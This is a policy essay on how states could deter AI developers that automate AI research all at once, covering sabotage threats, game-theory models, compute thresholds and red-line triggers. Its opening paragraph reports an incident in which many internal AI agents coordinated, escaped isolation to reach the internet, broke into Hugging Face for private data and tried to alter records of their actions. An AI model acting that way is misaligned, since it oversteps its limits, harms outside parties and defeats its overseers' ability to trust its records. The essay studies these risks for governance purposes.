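A developer can't assume its AI agents will fail one at a time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. This happened inside one company, so it is little evidence of whether a flaw would spread between rivals.

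Simultaneous crossing could also raise each project's risk of failure. Developers who know that five others are running recursions have less time for testing and more reason to skip it. If haste doubled each project's risk from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of the six would fail would rise to 47%, assuming the failures are independent.

Having many projects might also offer some protection. A participant in Grace's reading group quoted a 2007 talk by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who proposed a large community of AIs and humans under a common constitution. The AIs would watch one another because people would be too slow to do it. An AI that escaped control would then face others of similar ability, which might stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues assume instead that a single loss of control is enough to endanger everyone. Omohundro's proposal depends on most of the AIs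 being trustworthy, and shared flaws would undermine that.

Even when everyone crosses together, governments still have reason to fear losing control of AI, and in most of these cases that fear grows with the number of projects. They have reason to fear a monopoly only to the extent that a small lead might grow. The two fears lead to different policies. A government worried about a monopoly has no reason to object to automating its own AI research, but one worried about loss of control does. If six projects each carry an independent 5% risk of loss of control, stopping a rival's project through sabotage lowers the chance of at least one such loss from about 26% to 23%. A government running one of the six could get the same reduction by shutting down its own project, without attacking anyone.

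## Whom would a state act against if several had crossed?

A state that can sabotage only a few AI projects at once is in a similar position to police who can stop only a few speeding cars. "The Dynamics of Deterrence", a 2009 paper by the policy researchers Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, analyzes the problem police face. Both high and low rates of rule-breaking can sustain themselves. When many people break a rule, an overstretched enforcer can punish only a small share of them, so breaking it stays attractive. When few people do, the same enforcer can punish nearly all of them, so the number stays low.

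Kleiman and Kilmer were writing about crime. The application to AI projects below is not theirs, and its numbers are only illustrations.

### How many offenders can a limited threat cover?

Suppose that *n* developers cross the automation threshold and a state can attack *k* of them, which it picks at random. Each attack succeeds with probability *s*. A developer that crosses gains *G* if it escapes and loses *L* if an attack succeeds. A developer that stays below the threshold gains and loses nothing. If *n* is at least *k*, each crosser's risk is *ks*/*n*, so crossing pays when

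(1 − *ks*/*n*) × *G* > (*ks*/*n*) × *L*

which simplifies to

*ks*/*n* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose the state can make two attacks that each succeed 80% of the time, and that *G* is 1 and *L* is 3. Crossing is then worthwhile when the risk is below one in four.

| Developers that cross | Risk to each | Average result of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 80% | −2.20 |
| 3 | 53% | −1.13 |
| 4 | 40% | −0.60 |
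| 6 | 27% | −0.07 |
| 7 | 23% | +0.09 |
| 8 | 20% | +0.20 |

The threat holds for up to six crossers and fails from seven.

Suppose there are eight developers, as in the comparison of leading companies in August 2026. A developer that crosses alone faces an 80% risk, so nobody crosses if each expects the others to hold back. The risk to each falls to 20% if all eight cross, so everybody crosses if each expects the others to do so. Both outcomes are stable under the same threat from the state. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In this model, though, restraint is rational only for a developer that expects enough of the others to hold back.

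If the state could carry out three attacks instead of two, each of eight crossers would face a 30% risk, and crossing would no longer be worth the risk even if everyone did it. No one would cross, so the state would carry out no attacks instead of two. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, gives the general result that more enforcement capacity can reduce the amount of punishment as well as the number of violations.

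The model overstates the threat's deterrent effect in one respect, because it assumes that a developer loses nothing by holding back. A developer that stays below the threshold while its rivals cross may fall badly behind. If that counts as a loss of 1, the developer will cross whenever its average payoff from crossing is above −1. It then needs to expect only three others to cross, instead of six.

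Governments could make falling behind less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. A state that felt safe in second place would have less reason to cross the threshold after others had. But an industry that can withstand attacks is harder to sabotage, so if every state did this, *s* would fall as well.

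### Announcing an order

The state can eliminate the bad outcome without extra capacity by announcing in advance the order in which it will act against offenders, instead of choosing among them at random.

Suppose the state says it will go down a list of the eight developers, A to H, and attack the first two that have crossed. A and B then face an 80% risk if they cross, whatever the other six do. Their average result from crossing would be −2.2, which is worse than the −1 from falling behind, so they hold back. C and D can predict this, and they see that both attacks would then be available for them, so they face an 80% risk too and also hold back. The same reasoning applies to E and F, and then to G and H, so nobody crosses. A state with a single attack could get the same result by deterring one developer at a time.

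Kleiman describes a version of this that unfolds over time, which he calls "dynamic concentration". The police concentrate on some of the offenders until they change their behavior, then use the freed capacity on the next group. That works because most offenders break the rules repeatedly and can stop. A state would have fewer chances to move down its list of AI projects, since a recursion might be over in about a year. A developer that stopped partway would also still have the models it had built. The announcement therefore has to deter developers mainly before anyone crosses the threshold.

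General deterrence also depends on communicating the threat to the people it is meant to influence, as the systematic review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* explains. Focused programs go further and give likely offenders explicit, personal warnings. Governments could give such warnings privately, which would also avoid the diplomatic damage of publishing a ranked list of other countries' companies.

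The obvious approach is for a state to sabotage developers in the order they crossed. No developer would then want to cross first, and none can cross second until another has crossed. But intelligence services may be unable to tell who crossed first, especially if the crossings are only weeks apart. If the state broke ties at random, developers that crossed at nearly the same time would again each face only a chance of being sabotaged first. Developers could exploit this by deliberately crossing together.

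The announcement therefore needs a rule for which project to act against first, such as the one with the most computing power. That rule would suit China, since the first target would usually be an American company. The United States might prefer to start with the project that had the weakest safeguards, but outsiders would find safeguards much harder to judge than computing power. Starting with the project that was furthest ahead would nearly replace the absolute threshold with a relative one.

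### Three assumptions behind the order

The argument assumes that crossing the threshold is a choice, but a developer might cross it unintentionally after a software upgrade.

An announced order also works only if each developer knows its place in the order and the state can see who has crossed. If the state would notice only 30% of crossings and its attacks work 80% of the time, the first developer in line faces a 24% risk of a successful attack. That is below one in four, so crossing would be worthwhile for that developer even if it crossed alone. Announcing an order can direct a threat at particular developers, but it doesn't strengthen a threat that is too weak to deter a lone developer.

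The most doubtful assumption is that the state will act. A holds back because it believes the state would attack it even if the other seven had also crossed. But attacking A would then leave as many as seven recursions running, so the chance of a loss of control might barely fall. A might conclude that no government would risk a war for so small a benefit. The order of attack is therefore least believable when all eight have crossed, which is the case it is supposed to prevent. If A and B cross because they expect no attack and the state does attack them, it has no capacity left to attack C and D, who can then cross safely.

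*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives other reasons to doubt that states would act. States that feared a rival's growing power have sometimes started preventive wars, but leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. They may also be unable to eliminate a rival's program, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons.

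Disbelief will probably fade as automation advances, but the nuclear danger will remain. A state could make its threat more believable by promising a mild response, which it would be more willing to carry out, and relying on MAIM's escalation ladder for anything stronger. But a mild response harms the offender less, so *L* is smaller.

### Would sabotage hurt enough?

How much a victim loses in an attack matters as much as how likely the attack is. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country that halts its AI development loses its program, and that a maiming attack would do about the same damage. If so, *L* is zero, because a developer that crosses and is attacked is no worse off than one that held back. Crossing is then the better choice at any risk of attack below 100%, even for a developer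 that crosses alone.

This probably goes too far. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states threaten recursions specifically, so a developer that complied could keep selling its products and using AI to assist its researchers. A developer that crossed might lose some of that as well. If so, *L* is above zero, though perhaps well below 3. At *L* = 1, two attacks chosen at random would cover only three crossers.

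Mazarr doubts that states could carry out the threat at all, repeating an objection from the earlier commentary that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is much more exposed than Mazarr suggests, because it depends on very large data centers that are hard to hide, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.

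The two sides have different tasks in mind. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might well require hitting hundreds of targets, while interrupting one company's recursion might require hitting only a few. Simultaneous crossing favors Mazarr's side, because a state would have to act against several companies, each with several sites. If the state could manage only one attack instead of two, the random threat in the model would cover three crossers instead of six, even at *L* = 3.

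Some measures, such as restrictions on chip exports, can slow every company in a country, so a state using them would not have to choose among developers. But they also slow companies that have not crossed the threshold. They give a developer no reason to hold back if it expects the same treatment whether or not it crosses, so they can slow AI progress without deterring anyone.

A more basic problem is that sabotage may only delay a project. If a developer still finishes with most of its gain, it has lost nothing by crossing, so *L* is negative and no number of attacks makes crossing a mistake. The tabletop exercises in MIRI's essay, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, suggest that this could happen, since sabotage only slowed the two sides down. Abecassis had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game.

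The results of such games partly reflect what the designers and referees believe sabotage can do, but they agree with a more formal model, RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country has reason not to cooperate, and in the dominant equilibrium both sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Neither the games nor the model leads to the outcome MAIM's proponents want, in which the threat of sabotage makes sabotage unnecessary.

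Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might press on, but they argue that the threat would still be useful:

- The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research.
- A threat tied to recursion in particular might steer it toward less dangerous ways of improving AI.
- If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions before deciding what to do next.

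These benefits are clearest when there is one offender. When several developers have crossed, sabotaging one gives the others time to catch up or pull ahead. Refusing to stop is also weaker evidence of hostile intent, because a state that merely feared being left behind would refuse too. The case for imposing delay weakens less if the aim is to prevent loss of control, since slowing every project would give all of them more time to work on safety.

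### When the deterring state's own companies have crossed

The most likely enforcers, the United States and China, are in the race themselves, although the discussion so far has treated the deterring state as an outsider. The eight developers in the August comparison were five American companies and three Chinese ones. Neither government would sabotage its own companies, so each would face fewer than eight offenders.

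Suppose each government can make two attacks on randomly chosen companies, each attack has an 80% chance of success, and falling behind has a payoff of −1. If all three Chinese companies cross the threshold, each has an expected payoff of −1.13. This is worse than falling behind, so the American threat deters them. The Chinese threat doesn't deter the five American companies, because each has an expected payoff of −0.28 if they all cross. By this measure, the United States deters more easily because it has fewer foreign companies to target.

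The United States would lose that advantage if its own companies crossed. Chinese developers would then fall behind no matter what they did, and the American threat could not change that. In the model, if the loss from falling behind rose above 2.2, even a Chinese developer sure to be first in line would accept the 80% risk and cross.

The justification for sabotage would also weaken. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for complete dominance is the real act of coercion, and that a state which threatens to disrupt one is defending the balance of power. A government whose own companies were running recursions could not easily make that argument. If American developers had crossed the threshold and the United States then sabotaged the only Chinese project that could match them, it would create the monopoly that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

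Burdette and Demelash write in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a state might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for itself or to deny them to a rival. If the attacker and its target have both crossed the threshold, observers cannot tell which motive the attacker has, so its allies may be slow to support it and its victim has every reason to assume the worst.

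If a state announced that it would disrupt any project beyond a certain level, its own companies would also become legitimate targets under that rule, and its rivals could cite the rule to justify disrupting them. By current estimates, American companies would probably reach the threshold four to eight months before Chinese ones, so for much of that time the only projects subject to a consistently applied rule would be American.

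The remedy is for a state to restrain its own companies before it threatens anyone else's, and Abecassis reads MAIM as including such limits at home. This is much easier than sabotage, because a government can use its laws and inspectors without risking a war. The American government has already made Anthropic suspend a model. But Abecassis also warns that governments may leave their companies alone for fear of hurting their chance of winning. That fear would be strongest in a close race, where a government would see stopping its own companies as giving up the lead.

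### The fear of being struck first

Two states that crossed at the same time might each worry that the other was about to attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His example is a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

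A small calculation shows how this could happen between governments. Suppose a state loses 1 unit by attacking first, through retaliation and diplomatic damage, and 4 units by suffering a surprise attack. Attacking first then looks better once the state thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival is about to strike. If both governments put the chance at 20%, neither attacks, but a misread signal that raises one government's estimate to 30% could start a conflict neither wanted. Each also knows the other might misread a signal, which is a reason to raise its own estimate.

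AI could make such mistakes more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that leaders could miscalculate in a crisis when they face floods of AI-generated data and have very little time. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity, and fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also thinks that whoever reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack altogether. A government that believed this would think it was running out of time to act.

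*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND games about the "day after" the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the US government had. Those who believed that AGI would give an advantage to whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures. Shorter procedures would help a state respond before more developers had crossed the threshold, but they would also leave less time to discover that an alarm was false.

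A surprise attack is most tempting when it leaves the victim unable to retaliate, which is why vulnerable nuclear forces were so dangerous. An attack that only set an AI project back by a few months would leave the victim's missiles, spies and hackers in place. If Abecassis is right that sabotage only delays a project, MAIM is a weaker deterrent than its proponents hope, but states should also feel less pressure to strike first. That would change if AI became so useful in war that a state that lost its project could no longer retaliate.

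Fear can also lead a state to rush its own project instead of attacking its rival's. In a model of two states racing for AGI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the state in second place may deploy an unsafe system early to avoid losing everything if it learns that its rival is about to deploy. Verification keeps the race calm while both states are far from AGI, but near the end it can make them rush, because each can see how little time it has left. This happens because the winner takes nearly everything, so the paper recommends pairing verification with an agreement to share the gains. MAIM relies on transparency, and in a close race every state could think it was about to lose.

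### Allies and third countries

Countries other than the United States and China could also cross, with their own chips or an ally's help. Threats of sabotage are least credible between allies. The United States would be very unlikely to attack a British or French data center. It has better ways to influence an ally, including chip supply, access to American models and diplomacy.

Leaving allies out of the announced order would create another problem. China would probably count a recursion in an allied country as part of the American effort, since the United States might share in the results. American companies might also move their most advanced work to an exempt country. Each exempt project that crossed would give everyone still on the list more to lose by holding back, just as a crossing by the deterring state's own companies would.

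States outside the contest could benefit from it. If the United States and China slowed each other to half speed, as the tabletop exercises suggest they might try to, a third developer six months behind and working at full speed would catch up in a year. Either power might then feel obliged to threaten the third developer as well, using up some of the capacity it had reserved for its main rival.

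A state with no leading AI project of its own cannot cross the threshold, so it could threaten those that do without being accused of a double standard, and its rivals would have no AI project to sabotage in return. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If several rivals crossed together, such a country would have to disrupt more projects, though it would also have more models to try to steal.

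## Can the trigger be redrawn to pick out fewer projects?

If a threat weakens when many developers cross the line at once, a state might do better with a line that fewer of them cross. It could raise its absolute threshold or switch to a relative one, which depends on how far a developer is from the others.

Rules based on training compute give the best evidence of how the two kinds behave, because governments already use such rules and researchers have counted the models they cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

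### How many models would each kind of threshold catch?

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP. The first model in its data to do so was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The forecast's three scenarios differ in how much developers invest and how many compete at the top.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
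|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | 56 |

The last column shows how many models a relative threshold would catch. In the median scenario, the fixed limit catches an average of nearly 70 new models a year between 2027 and 2030, while the relative one catches about 11 in 2030. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the 11 is an assumption that Epoch AI fed into its forecast, based on a weak historical trend. But the counts differ because a fixed limit stays the same as more companies become able to afford large training runs, while a relative one rises with the largest run.

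Developments since then are hard to check. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from a dozen developers, but its list stops around the middle of 2025. Of the 25 models with numerical compute estimates, six used at least a tenth as much compute as Grok 3, and they came from five American companies. Only two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26 FLOP, so a fixed limit can catch very few developers while it is new.

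The relative threshold works less well if the record stops rising, because a limit set at a tenth of the record then stays fixed and followers gradually pass it. Epoch AI's forecast assumed that the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year, which would have raised the record nearly ninefold between February 2025 and July 2026. Yet in July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely above Grok 3's. One possible explanation, from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments.

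The true record may also be higher than the known one. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

Training compute has also become a poorer guide to ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that the computing power used for reinforcement learning (a later stage of training) and for answering now matters more than it did. It therefore defines frontier AI by performance, as any system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That threshold is also relative, and a relative threshold has to be narrow to pick out few projects. This one would have caught all eight leading developers in August 2026, because they were all within about six months of the leader.

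### The limits on computer exports

The United States has already tried basing a security policy on a fixed measure of computing power. During the 1990s it required licenses to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The licensing thresholds below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) and *Export Controls* (2000), by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. From 1996, they apply to the group of countries that included China and Russia.

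| Date | Speed above which an export needed a license, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Officials raised it mostly to keep it above the machines that anyone could buy. In August 2000 they expected a computer with eight ordinary processors, running at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. By 2004 a typical new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, selling any of them to a military buyer in China would have required a license.

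Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many slower machines, none of which needed a license. GAO found that such clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of August 2000. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they could not match a single fast machine. But government experts and the computer industry agreed that MTOPS was outdated, and in December 2005 the countries that coordinate these controls adopted a new measure.

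The government sometimes raised the limit before ordinary machines overtook it. The increase to 190,000 followed a letter from an industry coalition, and the White House justified it by predicting that ten named companies would soon sell computers that fast. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that by May 2002 only one of them did. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) similarly found that the 1996 increase rested on a study that lacked evidence for its claim that nobody could control such computers. The companies that a fixed limit restricts thus press the government to raise it, and they may also be the government's main source of information about whether the limit is out of date.

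Computers below the limit remained just as useful for weapons after it was raised. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report justifying that limit mentioned only 22 of them. By moving the limit with the market, the government in effect turned an absolute threshold into a relative one. It kept the controls off ordinary commerce but gave up controlling abilities it had earlier considered dangerous.

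Fixed limits on AI would probably become outdated faster. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), about twice as often as the export limit did. Proposals for international agreements have nonetheless mostly favored fixed numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would forbid training runs above a stated amount of compute. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and GPT-4, released in 2023, would have exceeded the two lowest.

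Revising the threshold also does more damage when the threat behind it is sabotage than it did for export licenses. Raising a licensing limit leaves a government with less paperwork. But if a government threatens to sabotage anyone who crosses a line, and moves the line each time somebody approaches it, its rivals learn that it does not intend to act.

### What a relative trigger would cost

A trigger based on a lead over everyone else can apply to only one developer at a time, which would solve the problem of having too many targets. A trigger set at a four-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have applied to Anthropic on November 9, 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 went five points ahead, and stopped applying eight days later, when OpenAI caught up. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the trigger might have applied to Anthropic by mistake.

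The result would last longer between states. American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, so a three-month limit on leads would already entitle China to sabotage them, even though nobody has started an intelligence recursion. A state could avoid this by counting a lead only once the leader had also reached a high level of automation. This combined trigger fits the fear of a strategic monopoly fairly well, because neither a large lead in ordinary AI nor a recursion in which nobody is ahead would set it off.

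The limit would still penalize a company that gained its lead through good engineering, with no intention of dominating anyone. The company could stay within the limit only by slowing down or helping its rivals. The quickest way to help them would be to publish its model, which would give the same abilities to developers with weaker safeguards.

A rival could make the leader appear to be over the limit by delaying a release. If a rival two months behind kept its best model secret for three months, the leader would appear to be five months ahead. Under a three-month limit, that would give the rival a pretext for sabotage.

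A relative trigger would also allow developers to advance together. Five developers that stayed within a month of each other could all automate their research completely without setting it off. That might be acceptable to a government worried only about a monopoly, but it would do nothing to prevent loss of control. A trigger meant to prevent loss of control has to be set at an absolute level of automation, so it would apply to every project that reaches that level.

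### What could a rival see?

Computing power and test scores are only stand-ins for what MAIM's proponents want to deter. A state could instead define its trigger by what a developer does: how many AI systems it runs as researchers, whether people still make the decisions, how fast it progresses, or whether it hides or fortifies its project.

Each of these has to be visible from another country. In the AI Frontiers essay, Arnold describes two ways observation can fail. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a dash to superintelligence and sabotage it (a false positive). If American spies missed a powerful new model design (a false negative), the response would come too late or never.

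Narrowing the trigger makes false positives a bigger problem. Suppose a state watches eight developers, with an 80% chance of noticing each one that has crossed the line and a 10% chance of wrongly accusing each one that has not.

| Developers that have crossed | Correct alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 3 of 8 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 17% |
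| 1 of 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 47% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds for any fixed error rates. A trigger that picks out a single project requires much better intelligence than one that catches nearly all projects.

Visibility also differs between countries. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because security at American companies is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese developers publish many of their models, but their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. A trigger that depends on inside information would therefore catch American projects more often, even if Chinese ones were doing the same things.

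Chan and colleagues provide the fullest list of possible evidence, proposing 14 metrics of research automation and its effects. They designed the metrics for companies and governments that cooperate, and the companies would collect most of the data. They acknowledge that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A company would be more tempted to do so if it feared sabotage by a foreign power.

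Applied to today's developers, the four triggers give quite different results:

| Trigger | Developers over the line today | What outsiders can see | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 AI researchers at work | Unknown, though all the leaders could probably afford it | Chips and data centers, but not their use | Run fewer, faster agents |
| No people in research decisions | Probably none | Very little | Keep people who approve everything |
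| Progress at twice the normal pace | None clearly | Scores of released models | Hold back the best models |
| Concealment or hardening | From none to all, depending on the definition | Construction and refused inspections | Call it ordinary security |

### Counting the AI researchers

The size of the research fleet seems the most concrete of the four. It comes from the illustration in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and a high enough threshold would exclude developers with few chips, most of whom are outside the United States.

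But the number of agents is a poor measure by itself, because 4,000 agents running 2.5 times as fast produce as much text as 10,000 at normal speed. A limit on the fleet's total computing power would account for speed, but it would become less strict over time. If AI algorithms keep becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year, a developer that stayed at the limit could run more than six times as much AI labor after two years. A developer could also divide the fleet among subsidiaries or rented data centers, much as buyers in the 1990s linked computers that were each below the export limit.

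Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a developer has more easily than what the developer uses it for. Running a finished model is called inference, and a chip does inference whether the model is answering a customer or working as an automated researcher. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much inference a company does for itself compared with for customers. Companies probably have this information already, since they plan their computing carefully, but it is among the most commercially sensitive on the list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives outside estimates of how five leading developers divide their computing power among research, training and inference. Such estimates might show a large shift toward internal use, but they could hardly confirm a count of 10,000 agents.

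Existing law offers little help in redrawing the trigger. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews current rules based on training compute and finds that none imposes any duty on inference, which is most of what a research fleet does. A developer can also use extra inference to get frontier performance from a model that stays below the training limit.

### Removing people from the decisions

A trigger based on who makes the decisions is closest to the definition of an intelligence recursion. It would probably apply to no project today, since neither Anthropic nor Google reports full automation, although it is unclear how much supervision OpenAI's "research intern" needs.

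Several of the proposed metrics are relevant here. A company could ask its researchers, each time they start a large training run or allocate computing power, how much an AI influenced the decision. It could also record how researchers spend their time, or list the actions that AI systems may take without approval. All of this happens inside the company, and Chan and colleagues point out that the written rules may not match practice, because a person's approval can become a formality. For example, a company could comply by having an employee approve every proposal without reading it.

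Outsiders can follow staff numbers more easily, partly because researchers list their jobs on sites such as LinkedIn. But staff numbers may be misleading, because people become more valuable while they are doing the last few things that AI cannot. A company might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it automated everything.

A more serious difficulty arises if AI does nearly all of the research but people still set its direction. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically, yet most metrics would barely change. Chan and colleagues also warn that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened. A state using them might see almost no change as the developer crossed the threshold, and then have little time to respond.

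### Measuring the pace of progress

A state could base the trigger only on a developer's results, not on how it works. This trigger would respond to the acceleration that makes a recursion dangerous, and companies already use versions of it. The latest version of Anthropic's safety policy, as Chan and colleagues quote it, sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year, measured at the 2018–2024 pace.

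No developer is clearly over such a line. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster between March and November 2026, but only at about 1.6 times the earlier rate of 14 points a year, and that estimate is based on very few models. Doubling the earlier rate would add only 3.5 points in three months, little more than the margin of error on a single score. A tenfold acceleration would add more than ten points a month, which would be much easier to detect.

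A company running a recursion could hide the acceleration by releasing only weaker models on a normal schedule. A state would then need spies to measure the pace and might learn of the acceleration only when the results appeared.

Faster progress can also have causes other than automation. Chan and colleagues propose measuring how much less computing power a given level of performance requires each year, but they caution that gains on this measure may come from better data or larger training runs. A developer that copies the leader's discoveries can also improve very quickly without automating any research, so the trigger might flag a developer that was only catching up.

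### Concealment and hardening

The remaining option is to threaten any developer that hides its work or fortifies it against attack, however advanced its project is. MAIM's proponents already treat fortification as a warning sign.

This trigger has an advantage over the other three when several developers cross the threshold together, because a developer could avoid it without slowing its research. If five companies automated their research and four admitted inspectors, only the fifth would face the threat, and the other four would have a reason to keep admitting them.

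How many projects the trigger picks out depends on how it defines concealment. All the leading developers use models before releasing them and keep their methods secret, so a definition that included these practices would cover all of them. A definition limited to secret facilities or buried data centers would cover far fewer, and public evidence doesn't show whether any developer has one for this purpose.

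A state can watch construction from space, so it can detect at least some hardening, but it can't see a project that has been successfully concealed. Arnold expects both sides to rely on extreme secrecy, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, and perhaps to spread false information that makes their progress look slower than it is. The threat would then apply mainly to those who hid their work badly.

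Ordinary security also complicates the trigger. Protecting a model against theft is good practice if it could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it also makes spying and sabotage harder. Openness carries the opposite risk, because whatever lets a rival verify a project may also help the rival copy it. Arnold notes that spying to monitor progress is hard to distinguish from spying to catch up. A workable rule would have to allow strong security while requiring some way for outsiders to check what a project is doing.

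A developer that stayed open to inspection could still lose control of its AI. Inspectors might notice the danger sooner, but the trigger would not apply.

### Does a more concrete line help?

The number of agents is fairly concrete but is a weak indicator of danger, while the removal of people from decisions is more closely tied to the danger but harder to define. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed saw the same trade-off in red lines generally. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good response, and even supporters saw problems with them.

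One problem is how to specify the trigger. A particular benchmark score is easy to check, but a model that isn't dangerous might reach it, and a dangerous one might not. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry better, but there is no agreed way to measure it. The forecasting researcher who warned that concrete lines drift away from the danger called this "an inherent struggle".

Participants also worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work, and that one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. A researcher at a frontier company expected AI systems to pass some near-term thresholds without much consequence, which would make the thresholds look silly in hindsight. Another predicted that verifying developers' compliance would be "a nightmare".

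A former frontier researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a real argument for simple limits, because a government that judges case by case which projects look threatening could always clear its own. A crude numerical limit may catch some harmless projects, but rivals can check whether a project exceeds it.

The study defined a red line as a limit whose crossing should bring a big response from developers or governments, so most participants probably had regulation in mind rather than foreign sabotage. Mistakes would matter more under MAIM, because sabotaging a harmless project may start a conflict, whereas a regulator that stops one by mistake can let it resume.

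Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed lines, often without being asked. They favored required reports on research automation and more outside knowledge of the models that companies use internally. Their preference fits best with the trigger based on concealment. Under that trigger, a state would ask developers to show what they were doing and threaten those that refused. It would not need to decide in advance how many agents are too many, or exactly when people have stopped making the decisions. The number of targets would depend on how many developers refused, which could be none or all of them.

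## Could a rule for all developers replace a threat against one?

A state can threaten one offender more easily than eight, and a rule that nearly every developer followed would leave few offenders to threaten. Under such a rule, the leading developers would all stop at an agreed limit or slow down together. Several people who run frontier companies asked for something like this in 2026.

### Why would anyone agree to slow down?

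No developer wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among American AI developers that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no single company can afford to start one. The prisoner's dilemma of the title is a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, and rate the outcomes from 0 to 4:

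| A developer's own choice | If the other slows down | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1, though both would prefer the 3 they could have had if both had slowed down.

A penalty can change this. If the others catch a racing developer with probability *q* and then impose a penalty *P*, the developer no longer gains by racing once *qP* is above 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if they catch more than half of all violations, but if they catch only one in five, the penalty has to exceed 5.

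The table assumes the developers are roughly level. A developer that was years ahead might expect to win the race and rate that outcome at 3.5 instead of 1. It would then have no reason to sign an agreement worth only 3.

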